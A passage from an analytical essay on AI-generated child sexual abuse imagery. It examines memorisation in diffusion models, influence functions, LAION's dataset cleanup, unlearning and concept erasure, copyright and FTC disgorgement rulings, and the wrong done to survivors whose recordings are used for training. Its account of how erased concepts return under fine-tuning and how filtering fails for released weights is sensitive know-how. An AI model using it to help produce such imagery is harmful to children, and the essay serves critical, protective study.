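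Children have begun to report such images themselves. The Internet Watch Foundation and the helpline Childline run Report Remove, a service that helps under-18s in Britain get sexual images of themselves off the internet. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports in which the child believed that at least some of the imagery was fake, against 397 in the whole of 2025, according to the foundation's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* (2026). Analysts confirmed that 268 of the 420 involved criminal imagery. The children themselves apply the label "fake", which covers ordinary photo editing as well as AI. Only children who know about both the picture and the service can report it. *Harm without limits* cites a study by UNICEF, ECPAT and Interpol in 11 countries that suggests a much larger problem. The study found that at least 1.2 million children had had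 their images turned into sexual deepfakes in the past year.

People whose likenesses have been used in such images describe them as harmful. A girl whose classmates made fake nudes of her when she was 14 said that although the body was not hers, "it has the same shame and the same guilt" as a real photo. Mara Wilson, who starred in *Matilda* as a child, wrote in the Guardian in January 2026 about "losing control of one's own narrative". The foundation presents Wilson as a victim of AI-generated imagery, but her article's headline distinguishes between the images that used her picture and what AI is now doing to others. If the images of her were made with older methods, her testimony is still relevant because she objects to the use of her likeness, whatever the method.

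A defender of generated images can truthfully say that nobody had to touch these children. One forum commenter went further and welcomed a new era of AI films in which "no real children are involved". The comment was among those praising a long film by a user who also trains and shares fine-tuned models. The foundation does not say whether that film reproduced a real child. If it did, the commenter was wrong, even if nobody had ever abused that child.

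### A face that belongs to no one

Suppose instead that someone fine-tunes a model on recordings of several victims, and it then produces an image of a child who resembles none of them. Some of the 202 models on the forum may work this way, since they reproduce a type rather than a particular person, but the foundation does not say what their makers trained them on. The image is wholly generated, premise 2 is true of it, and nobody who sees it will recognise a survivor. This is the only one of the three cases in which the claim that the image has no victim might be true.

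Whether it does depends on premise 3. The maker certainly used real children to make the *model*, and chose recordings of their abuse to train it. If training a model on such a recording wrongs the child in it, the maker wronged every one of these children before generating any pictures.

It is much less obvious that the generated picture wrongs the victims again. A model fine-tuned on photographs of twelve terriers might draw a terrier that never existed. Removing all twelve photographs would return the model to drawing terriers as the base model did, but removing just one might hardly change the drawing. Similarly, a picture may depend heavily on a group of victims but very little on any one of them. A defender can say that no particular child was needed for it. A critic can answer that if this excused the maker, adding more victims to the training set would give each of them a weaker complaint,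 which seems perverse.

Survivors' testimony does not settle the matter, because Megan and Wilson both object to pictures that people would think show them. A survivor whose recordings were used to train such a model might object just as strongly to pictures of a child who looks nothing like her, but she would first have to find out that they exist. The defence also depends on the output resembling none of the children. A model trained on images of only a few victims may sometimes come close to reproducing one of them, and a viewer who has never seen the originals could not tell.

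## What a training image leaves behind in a model

How much a model depends on a training picture, and whether it can reproduce it, follows from the rule by which training corrects the model's estimates of noise. Let x be the picture, stored as a long list of numbers for the brightness of its dots, and c its caption. Let n be the random noise, σ the noise level and w the weights, so that the noisy picture is x + σn. The error of the model, F, is then

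L = ‖n − F(x + σn, σ, c; w)‖²

which is the sum of the squared differences between the true noise and the model's estimate. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) builds its general account of diffusion models on a loss with the same ingredients: noise levels, random noise and captioned pictures.

The gradient of L lists, for every weight, how the error would change if that weight were slightly larger. The training program uses it to correct the weights:

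new w = w − η × (gradient of L)

The step size η is tiny, and the update for the next picture starts from the weights this one produced. A training picture affects a model only through updates like these.

When the noise is heavy, the picture is almost invisible and the model must rely mostly on the caption. If a million different pictures have the caption "lighthouse", the estimate with the smallest average error is a compromise among them all. But if one photograph appears many times with the same unusual caption, the estimate with the smallest error is one that reproduces that photograph. The same procedure can therefore produce a general ability to draw lighthouses or a near-copy of one picture.

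A training picture can leave three kinds of trace in a model. A memorised copy lets the model reproduce the picture nearly unchanged. A recognisable likeness lets it draw the person or thing in the picture in new scenes, as with the models of Olivia. A diffuse influence is any other effect the picture has on the model's output. If a model outputs a memorised photograph of abuse or a recognisable likeness of a victim, the output shows a real child, and premise 2 of the argument is false. If only a diffuse influence remains, the output may show nobody, and the dispute is entirely about premise 3, that nobody used a child in making the image.

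### Memorised copies

Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, showed that image models memorise some of their training pictures. They generated large numbers of images with Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen and used a statistical test to pick out those that probably came from the training data. For Stable Diffusion they made 500 images per caption and recovered over a hundred near-identical copies, including company logos and photographs of identifiable people. One was a photograph of a woman that the model reproduced when given her name. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey of the field, puts the total at over a thousand, which presumably includes copies from smaller models that the team trained itself. Because the researchers selected the captions, neither number measures the share of the whole training set that the models had memorised.

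To find out why copying happens, the team trained hundreds of smaller models on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures of animals and vehicles, and varied the settings from one to the next. Diffusion models leaked more than twice as much training data as GANs, an older kind of image generator. According to *Responsible Diffusion*, how often a picture appeared in the data of large models clearly correlated with how often the researchers could extract it, and removing duplicates reduced copying.

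*Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026) argues that copying also comes in degrees. It measured copying on a small sample of LAION pictures and warns that its rates probably understate copying in practice. *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models* (2026) distinguishes copies of a whole picture from copies of a template, such as a fixed layout with different details, and from local copies, which reproduce only part of a picture. Local copies are harder to detect, according to *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026). A victim's face in an otherwise new scene could be a local copy, and a program that compares whole pictures might well miss it.

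The same paper reviews evidence that copying depends on the size of the dataset, the number of duplicates and the capacity of the model. When fine-tuning stores its changes in a small separate file, a file with more room for changes memorises more. Copies should therefore be most common from models fine-tuned on few pictures, and rare for a picture that appears once among billions.

None of these studies looked for memorised photographs of abuse, and a researcher who extracted one would have produced CSAM. Thiel found that some abuse images appeared up to eight times in one segment of LAION-5B, which makes them more likely to be memorised than images that appear once. No one knows whether eight copies among billions of images are enough for a model to memorise one.

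Much recent work aims to stop models from reproducing images they have memorised. In *You Don't Need All That Attention*, Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou (2026) steer the removal of noise away from the original picture and towards a different one that still fits the caption. The method worked on two model designs without making the images worse. But it acts during generation and doesn't change the weights, so they may still be able to produce a copy even if attempts to get one from the protected model fail.

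### Whether weights are copies in law

In November 2025, two courts ruled on whether a model can count as a copy of the works it was trained on. Both were copyright cases that did not involve abuse images.

In London, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about the training itself because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. It still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. British law defines such a copy partly by how it was made, and Getty said it was enough that making the weights had involved copying its photographs. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Mrs Justice Smith (2025) disagreed. She accepted that an intangible thing, such as a file in cloud storage, can be an infringing copy, but held that it must have contained a copy at some point. She compared the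 model with a memory chip in an earlier case, which was an infringing copy only for the short time that it held the copied work. She found that Stable Diffusion's weights had never contained a copy and were "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

Both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion's weights stored no copies, so the judge did not have to decide whether the model had memorised anything. Getty's concession was generous, because Carlini and colleagues had extracted near-identical pictures from Stable Diffusion two years earlier, though these were not necessarily Getty's. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) thinks that another copyright owner might have more success arguing that the weights "effectively" store a work, especially a distinctive one that the model had learned too closely.

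The Munich Regional Court heard something like that argument in a case that GEMA, the German music rights society, brought against OpenAI over song lyrics. Two versions of ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics without deceptive prompts. In Taylor Wessing's translation, the court found the lyrics "reproducibly fixed" in the models and said it did not need to decide how memorisation works in detail. German law lets people copy works to mine text and data, but Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, explains that the court applied this exception only to assembling the training data, not to training the model.

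In July 2026 GEMA won a second case in Munich, against the music generator Suno, which must pay damages (Rath, 2026, *Klage der Gema*). *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (The Freelance, 2026) reports that this time the court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file. Such a file loses some detail of a picture or song, but we still call it a copy. The Freelance takes this to contradict the London ruling directly.

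The rulings conflict less than that suggests. In the Munich case, the models had reproduced works, while in the London case it was agreed that there were none to extract. Both courts could be right about their own facts, since a model can memorise a few of its training works and merely learn from the rest. Neither ruling is final. Smith gave Getty permission to appeal because the point has "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (quoted in Tobitt, 2025). The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. The Munich ruling on lyrics is also under appeal, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI*.

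If a criminal court reasoned as the Munich court did, a person with a copy of the weights might count as possessing any abuse photograph that the model could reproduce. Neither court held that a model contains a work merely because the work influenced it. Most of the abuse images in LAION-5B probably did no more than influence the models trained on them.

### Measuring influence

To define the influence of a training picture z, choose some number f that describes what the model does, such as how red it paints a lighthouse. Then compare two models, one trained on the whole dataset D and one trained on everything except z:

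influence of z = f(trained on D) − f(trained on D without z)

Some authors subtract the other way round, which only reverses the sign. As *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) points out, retraining the model once for every picture in the dataset would cost far too much. Researchers therefore estimate the answer from the finished model with an influence function:

influence of z ≈ − (gradient of f) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of L for z)

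The last term gives the direction in which z pushes the weights. H, the Hessian, measures how steeply the total error over all the pictures rises when the weights move. Dividing by H shrinks the push in directions where the error rises steeply, because the other pictures constrain the weights there. The gradient of f converts the remaining shift in the weights into a change in the output.

As a toy example, suppose a dataset of five billion pictures includes a million of lighthouses, and a very simple model has one weight for lighthouses, which sets the percentage of the tower that it paints red. If training minimises the squared error, the weight settles at the average percentage across the million pictures. Ten of them show the same tower, which is entirely red, and the rest average 20 per cent.

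With all ten photographs in the dataset, the model makes 20.0008 per cent of a tower red. Leaving out one photograph lowers that by 0.00008 of a percentage point, and leaving out all ten lowers it to 20 per cent. No viewer could see either change. But if the developer left out all million lighthouse pictures, the model would have no data from which to learn what colour to use. Each picture therefore has almost no influence on the colour, even though the pictures together determine it completely.

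Now suppose someone fine-tunes this model on the ten photographs alone. The photographs pull the weight towards 100, and we assume its old value of 20 counts as much as one photograph. The weight then settles at the average of ten 100s and one 20, which is 92.7.

| Photographs left out | Base model paints red | Fine-tuned model paints red |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0008% | 92.7% |
| One | 20.0007% | 92.0% |
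| All ten | 20% | 20% |

One photograph now has an influence of 0.73 points, about 9,000 times its influence in the base model. The ten together have an influence of 72.7 points, about a hundred times that of one photograph. Leaving out just one makes little difference because the other nine still pull the weight in the same direction. The same is true of the terrier photographs in the previous section.

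The influence function's estimate is close here for one photograph but far off for ten. At 92.7, the error for one photograph has a slope of 14.5 and the total error has a curvature of 22, so the estimate is 14.5 ÷ 22, or 0.66 points. The true value is 0.73. Adding ten such estimates gives 6.6 points, but the true figure is 72.7.

Such underestimates are common with real data too. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) picked 1,700 groups of examples from each of five datasets, with each group making up between 0.25 and 25 per cent of the data. They retrained a model without each group and compared the true effect with the estimate. The estimates ranked the groups in nearly the right order, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, but were usually too small. However, these models were simple classifiers whose error has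 a single lowest point. *Sensitivity Analysis for Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that influence functions assume this, and that in deep networks the estimates are sensitive to how the network was set up. We should not expect the estimates to be as reliable for an image generator.

Recent work on data attribution tries to trace a generated image back to the training pictures that influenced it most. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* compares the generated image's gradients with those of each training picture, and compresses the comparison so that it takes much less computing. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* points out that a training picture's relevance may vary during generation, in which case a single score misses that variation.

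Zhao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, compare small patches of the generated image with patches of the training pictures, without using the model. Their results come close to those of gradient methods, and the method is useful when a company keeps its weights private. But it would give the same scores for a model that had not been trained on those pictures, so it cannot show that a particular child's photograph was used to train a particular model. All these methods also need the training pictures for comparison, and few developers now disclose which pictures they used.

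### Combining things a model has only seen apart

In the toy example, the red photographs pulled the model in a direction that no other picture did. A picture has less influence when other pictures in the training data have a similar effect. A model can draw an apple-shaped armchair without any pictures of one in its training data, so adding a single photograph of such a chair might change very little. The same may be true of abuse images in a dataset that already contains children and adult pornography. For that reason, child-safety organisations recommend that developers remove CSAM and also keep all pictures of children out of any dataset that includes adult sexual content.

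In December 2025, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues published the first test of that advice, *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. Since they could not lawfully or ethically generate CSAM, they used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. They trained pairs of models from scratch on two public collections, one of 2.3 million pictures and one of 34.3 million. One model in each pair was trained on the whole collection, and the other on what remained after software removed every picture it judged to show a child. Both models started from the same weights and were trained on the remaining pictures in the same order with the same random noise.

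This nearly computes influence as it is defined, but for a large group of pictures instead of one. The result is inexact because the software missed some children and removed many pictures that had no children in them. The best of more than 20 detection methods found about 94 per cent of the pictures of children, which would still miss millions in a dataset of billions.

The filtered models could still draw a child wearing glasses, but less reliably. People who rated the images were about two points less confident, on a seven-point scale, that the images showed such a child, and the children looked at least six years older. Still, a dozen attempts made success very likely. Further training on pictures of children undid most of the effect, and filtering made no significant difference to models the researchers had adapted to one particular child. The researchers conclude that filtering gives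 limited protection if a developer keeps the weights private and none if it releases them.

Filtering also changed pictures unrelated to the target. Models trained without the flagged pictures drew mothers who looked older, and those trained on the larger collection had more trouble drawing playgrounds. These changes are visible effects of diffuse influence. A snapshot of a girl on a swing helps teach a model what swings look like, so it may influence a generated picture of an empty playground.

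A model can't combine things it has never learned, though. Creţu and colleagues tried to get an early version of Stable Diffusion to draw a cartoon character that appeared only after its training, and no description worked. After further training on pictures of the character, the model could draw the character wearing glasses. They also mention an earlier model whose developers removed pictures of people from its data and then could not get it to draw anyone. Leaving a subject out of the data completely made a large difference, but further training on that subject could undo this.

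It is unclear how far these results apply to abuse images. Creţu and colleagues chose glasses because they alter how a child looks, as nudity does, but acknowledge that CSAM is more complex and that a model's abilities may differ between the two. Their models were also much smaller than commercial ones. Finally, they removed ordinary pictures of children, whereas premise 3 concerns what happens if a developer removes only the abuse images, which the researchers could not lawfully test.

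How much abuse images influence a model's output probably depends on the kind of model. If someone fine-tunes a model on recordings of abuse, those recordings probably determine much of what it produces, as the ten lighthouse photographs did. In a base model, their combined influence may well be small, except where they showed something no other picture did or where many copies of one image reinforced each other.

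The abuse images' contribution to a generated picture can be small without being zero, whatever moral weight it deserves. Almost any change to the training data slightly shifts the model's weights, which slightly changes almost every output. A defender who says that a base model would have produced the same picture without the abuse images is therefore probably wrong, though the difference may be too small for a viewer to notice.

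## Whether deleting images from a dataset changes models already trained

Deleting an image from a dataset prevents future models trained on the cleaned dataset from learning from that image, but it doesn't change existing models. A training image affects a model only by changing its weights during training. If a developer trains a model on a photograph of a lighthouse and then deletes the photograph, the model will still draw lighthouses the same way.

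People who call for the deletion of abuse images may want nobody to possess the images, no later model to learn from them, existing models to lose what they learned from them, or existing models to lose the ability to produce such pictures. Deleting files goes a fair way towards the first two aims. It does nothing for the last two, which require changing the existing models or getting rid of them.

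### What LAION removed

LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023, when the Stanford study appeared, and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. Working with the Internet Watch Foundation, C3P and Thiel, it removed 2,236 links. LAION (2024) explains that it did so without opening a link or looking at a picture. In early 2023, it had computed a hash of each image to guard against tampering with the dataset. For the cleanup, it compared these hashes with its partners' lists of known CSAM. This gave it an advantage over Thiel, because it could recognise a known image even if the link had since died.

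C3P supplied 14 million hashes and the Internet Watch Foundation 2.2 million. C3P's list matched 1,129 entries in the dataset, the foundation's matched 18, and a further list from Thiel matched 1,714. Many entries matched more than one list, so the three lists together matched 2,236 entries. These include the 1,008 that outside analysts had validated for Stanford. LAION infers that the other 1,228 links were very likely dead. But Stanford had also found 2,218 suspected entries that nobody had confirmed, so some of the 1,228 may have been live links that no analyst had checked.

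LAION's "strict upper bound" of 2,236 holds only for links to images its partners knew about in July 2024. LAION would also have missed many altered copies of known images, because it used cryptographic hashes, which change when a picture is re-saved. Thiel supplied 3,114 hashes, but only 1,714 entries matched them. LAION does not explain the gap, but one possible reason is that some websites re-saved their pictures between LAION's visit and Thiel's.

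To catch images that weren't on any list, LAION also removed about 65 million entries that its classifier had scored above 0.95 for explicitness and whose captions contained suspicious words. A stricter version of the dataset leaves out 176 million entries, including most adult sexual content. LAION says it chose 0.95 because no match had scored lower, but its log records 92 images from Thiel's search with lower scores. An unlisted image with a low score or an innocent caption could therefore still be in the dataset.

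Laboratories that hold the old version of the dataset can compare it with the new one and delete the entries that were removed, along with any pictures they downloaded from those links. They then no longer possess the known abuse images. The comparison does not reveal which links led to abuse images, because tens of millions of entries were removed and nearly all of them are harmless.

Nobody can make every holder do this, and old copies also remain publicly available. Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* describes finding what appeared to be the original LAION-5B on Hugging Face after LAION had withdrawn it. Anyone with an account could get it until Thorn reported it and the site disabled access. Removing a link from the dataset also leaves the photograph on the website where LAION found it. LAION found it worrying that about a thousand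 links to already known images still worked more than a year after it assembled the dataset.

Developers who train models on Re-LAION-5B therefore avoid most of the abuse images known in 2024. The cleaning did not change the early versions of Stable Diffusion, which were trained in 2022.

### What it would take to remove an image's influence

Researchers use the word "unlearning" for changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, set out the formal definition. Let D be the training dataset, F the pictures the model should forget, and R the rest. Training involves chance, since the order of the pictures and the added noise vary, so training twice on the same data gives slightly different weights. Train(R) therefore stands for a whole distribution of possible models. Unlearning is exact if, for every D and F,

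distribution of Unlearn(Train(D), F) = distribution of Train(R)

Someone who inspected every weight of the resulting model then could not tell whether it had been trained on F and had F's influence removed, or had never been trained on F.

Approximate unlearning only requires the two distributions to be close. The developer picks a measure of distance and a tolerance τ, and the distance must not exceed τ. A common version uses two small numbers, ε and δ. For every set S of possible models,

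P(unlearned model is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in S) + δ

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. Suppose S contains all models that paint more than a fifth of a lighthouse red, and half of all retrained models do so. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, the chance that the unlearned model does so must be between about 45 and 55 per cent.

Exact unlearning removes only the influence of the images in the forget set, F. An abuse image that nobody has identified is not in F, so its influence on the model would remain. Gaps in the hash lists would therefore limit any attempt to repair a model, just as they limit Re-LAION-5B.

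The definition also uses a retrained model as its standard, and a retrained model may still be able to do what people want to prevent. In the toy example of the previous section, the base model paints 20.0008 per cent of a tower red, and would paint 20 per cent if its developer retrained it without the ten red photographs. If the developer instead altered the model so that it never used red, it would be much further from the retrained model. Similarly, if a base model can produce CSAM by combining things that appeared separately in its training data, exact unlearning of the abuse images would leave much of that ability in place.

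*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on openly licensed pictures. Its training data contained no unlicensed Disney drawings, but the model can still generate a recognisable Mickey Mouse because the data included photographs of the character that people had taken and shared. In a footnote, Bogen and colleagues name CSAM as a case where removing training data may be necessary but not sufficient.

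Discarding the model and training a new one on R is the only method certain to meet the definition. If R contained no abuse images, premise 3, that nobody used a child in making the picture, would be much easier to defend for the new model's outputs. But retraining a large model is very expensive, and Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) write in *eval-unlearn* that it often fails to stop unwanted content because models combine concepts. For example, the developers of Stable Diffusion 2 left out the pictures that LAION's classifier had rated most explicit, but according to Creţu and colleagues, later studies showed that the model could still produce sexually explicit images.

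Some training procedures limit how much of a model a developer must retrain when someone asks for a deletion. They give the same guarantee as retraining from scratch with less computation. But the developer has to adopt them before training begins, so they don't help with models already trained without them.

Other methods adjust the finished weights. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025) explains that "certified" methods come with a proven limit on how far the result can be from a retrained model, and that some make a single correction called a Newton step. This resembles the influence function in reverse, since it estimates how the unwanted pictures moved the weights and then moves them back. As we have seen, such an estimate can fail badly for a group of pictures. Bogen and colleagues point out that the proofs depend on particular assumptions and that researchers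 developed nearly all these methods for classifiers, which sort pictures rather than generate them.

The usual way to calculate how a picture changed a model's weights requires the picture itself. A developer who has deleted every abuse image from its training data can no longer do that calculation, and keeping the images for that purpose would mean continuing to possess them. The first aim, ending possession, therefore conflicts with the third, removing influence. Retraining avoids the conflict because it requires only the remaining pictures.

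### Erasing a concept

Because retraining is so expensive, most work on image models instead pursues concept erasure, which tries to stop a model from drawing a kind of thing, such as lighthouses, regardless of which pictures it learned from. Mansi and colleagues built software to compare twelve methods, which they sort into three families. Some train the model further, some calculate new weights in one step, and some steer each image as the model generates it. The last family leaves the weights unchanged, so it cannot remove anything that training put there.

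The usual approach is to attach the word to something else. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, explain that most methods map the unwanted concept to a neutral one or to an empty caption. A stronger version, which Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, use, makes the model move away from the concept. Let e("lighthouse") be the original model's estimate of the noise in a picture when the caption is "lighthouse", and e(∅) its estimate when there is no caption. The difference between them is the effect of the word. Further training teaches the model to respond to "lighthouse" with

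e(∅) − λ × (e("lighthouse") − e(∅))

where λ is a positive number that sets the strength of the push. The word that used to steer the picture towards a lighthouse now steers it away.

The formula does not use information about which photographs in the original dataset the model learned about lighthouses from, so the method cannot isolate the influence of any one of them. A developer could apply it without knowing whether a particular picture was in the training data.

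Erasure works well when the test is a direct request for the erased subject. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025), Lu, Kriplani and colleagues tested seven methods on ten kinds of object and three styles of painting. When they asked for the erased subject by name, a classifier recognised it in fewer than 5 per cent of the pictures. But less direct tests showed that several models could still draw it. Lu and colleagues therefore distinguish models that avoid a subject from models that have lost the ability to draw it. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) similarly concludes that current methods mainly disrupt the connection between words and pictures.

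More thorough removal damages the rest of the model. Lu and colleagues tested how often a classifier recognised a model's pictures of unrelated things after a subject had been removed. It recognised 52 to 60 per cent for the three methods that best resisted attempts to recover the subject, and 70 to 75 per cent for the four gentler methods. Bui and colleagues reduced this kind of damage by choosing a suitable replacement for each concept instead of using the same neutral one for all of them.

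Erased concepts can also return after further training, even when nobody intends it. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, found this for harmless subjects such as cars and ships. They tested seven erasure methods. With some, the concepts returned almost completely, and with one the return was barely measurable. They also proved, for a simplified model, that some return is unavoidable whenever further training moves the weights in a direction that overlaps with what the model was supposed to forget.

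In 2026, Li and colleagues developed a concept-erasure method designed to withstand ordinary further training. It held up better than most of the six other methods they compared it with. They acknowledge that no method of this kind, including theirs, can guarantee that a concept stays erased if someone deliberately trains the model on it again. Erasure is therefore most useful to a company that keeps its model's weights private and controls all later training.

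Yoon and colleagues think researchers should stop calling this unlearning. In their example, a developer trains a language model on solutions to mathematical problems without permission, then makes it refuse those problems. If the model also learned from the solutions how to reason about other problems, their influence remains, however reliably it refuses. Similarly, an image model that no longer draws lighthouses may still draw better towers because it was trained on lighthouse photographs. Concept erasure may reduce what a model trained on abuse imagery can produce, but the model was still trained on that imagery, so premise 3 is no easier to defend for its outputs.

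### Why success is hard to check

If a developer says it has removed the influence of abuse images from a model, testers cannot, with few exceptions, lawfully check by trying to make the model produce such images or by comparing its outputs with the originals. For the same reason, Creţu and colleagues cannot confirm that a child wearing glasses was a good stand-in for abuse imagery in their tests. They expect most people who design such defences to face the same barrier.

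Testing is difficult even for lighthouses. Creţu and colleagues measure how secure a model is by the number of attempts someone would need to get an unwanted picture. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

Suppose a model trained to forget lighthouses still draws one in every thousand attempts, on average. A tester who makes 100 pictures has a 90 per cent chance of seeing none and may conclude that the erasure worked. A user who makes 3,000 has a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one. The tester also has to guess which prompts users will try, and nobody can test them all. Creţu and colleagues add that current theory cannot prove that a model can never produce a certain kind of picture.

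If a treated model produced AI-generated CSAM, the tester could not tell whether the influence of the abuse images had survived or the model had combined innocent pictures of children with adult pornography. To find out, the tester would have to compare it with models retrained without the abuse images. Bogen and colleagues point out that two models trained on the same data can give quite different results for the same prompt. The abuse images probably had only a small influence on a base model, and this random variation could easily hide it. For the early Stable Diffusion models, a fair comparison may no longer be possible, because many of the links to the ordinary pictures no longer work either.

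Examining a model's outputs therefore cannot establish that its developer has removed the influence of abuse images. A record of how the developer made the model, including which images it used and how it checked them, is better evidence.

### Withdrawing the models

When LAION released its cleaned dataset, Thiel praised the improvements but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" from distribution, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway had removed one of those models, Stable Diffusion 1.5, from Hugging Face the day before, calling this a "planned deprecation" of models and code that were not actively maintained. The statement quoted by ABC News does not mention abuse images. David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had contacted Runway shortly before the removal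 to ask why the model was still available, so outside pressure may have played a part.

By then people had been able to download the model for 22 months. Removing it from one website did not affect the copies they had made, and Thorn found no sign that other sites hosting it had removed it. Researchers trying to make image models safer evidently still had no trouble getting the weights. In November 2026, more than two years after the removal, Li and colleagues reported experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Nearly all the methods in the benchmark by Mansi and colleagues run on version 1.4, a related model that is equally old.

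People had also built new models from version 1.5. A derived model starts with everything the original learned, including whatever it learned from abuse images, and deleting the original does not change this. A hobbyist who trains version 1.5 to draw watercolour landscapes and shares the result under a new name is sharing a model with the same training history, perhaps without knowing it.

Thorn therefore asks websites to remove derived models as well, until someone has rebuilt them without CSAM. It asks for this whether or not anyone has shown that the abuse images noticeably changed any output. Thorn reasons that training on CSAM changes a model's weights, and that this change affects everything the model makes, including innocent pictures. This is probably true, but we can't tell from it how much the change matters.

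Thorn also has a more practical reason for withdrawing version 1.5. The model can produce AI-generated CSAM, regardless of why it can. That reason would also justify withdrawing a model trained on clean data if it had the same ability. Rebuilding version 1.5 without the abuse images would address Thorn's complaint about the model's origin, but perhaps not about what it can do. Thorn accepts that cleaning the original developers' data would have had a limited effect unless the hobbyists who trained the model further had taken the same care.

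### Orders to destroy a model

Runway acted voluntarily, but regulators can compel a company to delete a model. Since 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered several companies to destroy models built on data they should not have had. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement, which *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (Lee, 2025) defines as the "destruction of models tainted by illegality".

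The first such order concerned Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had improperly collected information about Facebook users. The FTC told it to delete that information and any algorithms or equations "that originated, in whole or in part," from it (quoted in Jotwell). In January 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, which had used customers' photographs to develop face recognition. The settlement used the term "Affected Work Product" for the models and algorithms the company had to give up, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). Gesser, Rubin and Gressel quote a statement about the case that describes this as a change of course, because the FTC had previously let offenders keep technology that owed much of its value to "ill-gotten data". CyberScoop counted five cases, including one against a diet app for children and one over videos from Amazon's Ring cameras.

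According to Jotwell, the reason for the remedy is that companies should not profit from models trained on wrongfully obtained personal data. The orders therefore depend on how a company made a model, not on what the model produces. The words "in whole or in part" mean that a regulator does not have to measure how much the data influenced the outputs, which nobody can currently do for abuse images. Read literally, those words would cover a model even if only one in a million of its training pictures was an abuse image.

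A court might find that disproportionate. Bogen and colleagues consider a similar question in European privacy law, which lets people ask companies to erase their data. They think destroying an entire model at one person's request would probably go too far, since the model also depends on data from thousands of others. The objection seems weaker when the data records a child's abuse, which the developer should never have used. But the five cases concerned consumers' personal data, and none tested how far the remedy extends to an image generator trained on a small number of abuse images among billions of ordinary ones.

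Destroying every copy of a model would remove both its ability to produce such pictures and any influence the abuse images had on its weights. An order could achieve this for a model that exists only on a company's own servers. But an order binds the company it names, and if Runway destroyed all its copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, people who had downloaded the model could still use it.

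## What wrong is done to a child whose image is used for training

Suppose a developer trains a model on a recording of a child's abuse, then deletes the model before anyone generates an image with it. If the child in the recording still has a complaint against the developer, it must be about the training itself.

### Abuse, circulation and use

The abuser wronged the child first, and people who later share or keep the recording do a further wrong. In the findings of the *Amy, Vicky, and Andy Child Pornography Victim Assistance Act of 2018*, the US Congress quotes a professional society's view that the abuse, the recording and its circulation become "psychologically intertwined" and that each makes the harm worse.

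The history of a woman known in court as Amy shows how much damage circulating abuse images can do. Kennedy (2014) recounts it in the US Supreme Court's opinion in *Paroline v. United States*. When Amy was eight and nine, her uncle abused her in order to make pictures. She had therapy, and by 1999 her therapist's notes described her as "back to normal". She seemed to do less well in her teens, and learning at 17 that people were trading the pictures online was a major blow. She told the court that it was like being abused "over and over and over again".

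Someone who trains a model on such a recording puts it to a new use. Training usually involves making another copy, but it can happen without the recording circulating any further. Suppose a police analyst who lawfully holds a recording to identify the child in it also uses it, on the same computer, to help train an image generator. Nobody new gets a copy and nobody looks at the recording again, yet the analyst seems to have done something to the child that the investigation did not.

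The natural explanation is that the child never consented to this use, but nobody could have consented at the time. A small child cannot agree to such a recording, and the adult who would normally decide on the child's behalf may be the abuser. An adult survivor could in principle agree to some uses, though American law gives her little power to do so. The 2018 Act lets victims inspect recordings of themselves at a court or government facility during a criminal case, but forbids copying them.

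Because the developer has nobody to ask for consent, the only acceptable uses of the image are those we can justify without it, such as a police search for the child. Training a general image model is hard to justify without consent, since the developer could have used other pictures.

This also helps with Benn's worry that training data gives every generated picture millions of victims. People who post holiday photos have chosen to let strangers see them, even if they never imagined that a company would train a model on them. But every copy of the recording of a survivor's abuse is on the web against her will. People whose ordinary photos end up in a dataset may also have a complaint, but a weaker one.

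### Harm that nobody feels

Most survivors whose pictures were in LAION-5B will probably never find out. Feinberg defines harm as a wrongful setback to someone's interests, meaning the things they have a stake in, such as health, money or a good name. A person can be harmed in this sense without feeling anything. If an accountant quietly empties your savings account, you are worse off that day, even if you don't find out until you read the bank statement.

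The theft will probably affect your life sooner or later, though. It is harder to say whether something can harm you if it never affects your life. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in an essay on death that it can. A man whose friends betray and ridicule him behind his back has suffered a misfortune, even if they are always polite to his face. Nagel thought that betrayal is bad for us even before we discover it, and that this is why discovering it makes us unhappy.

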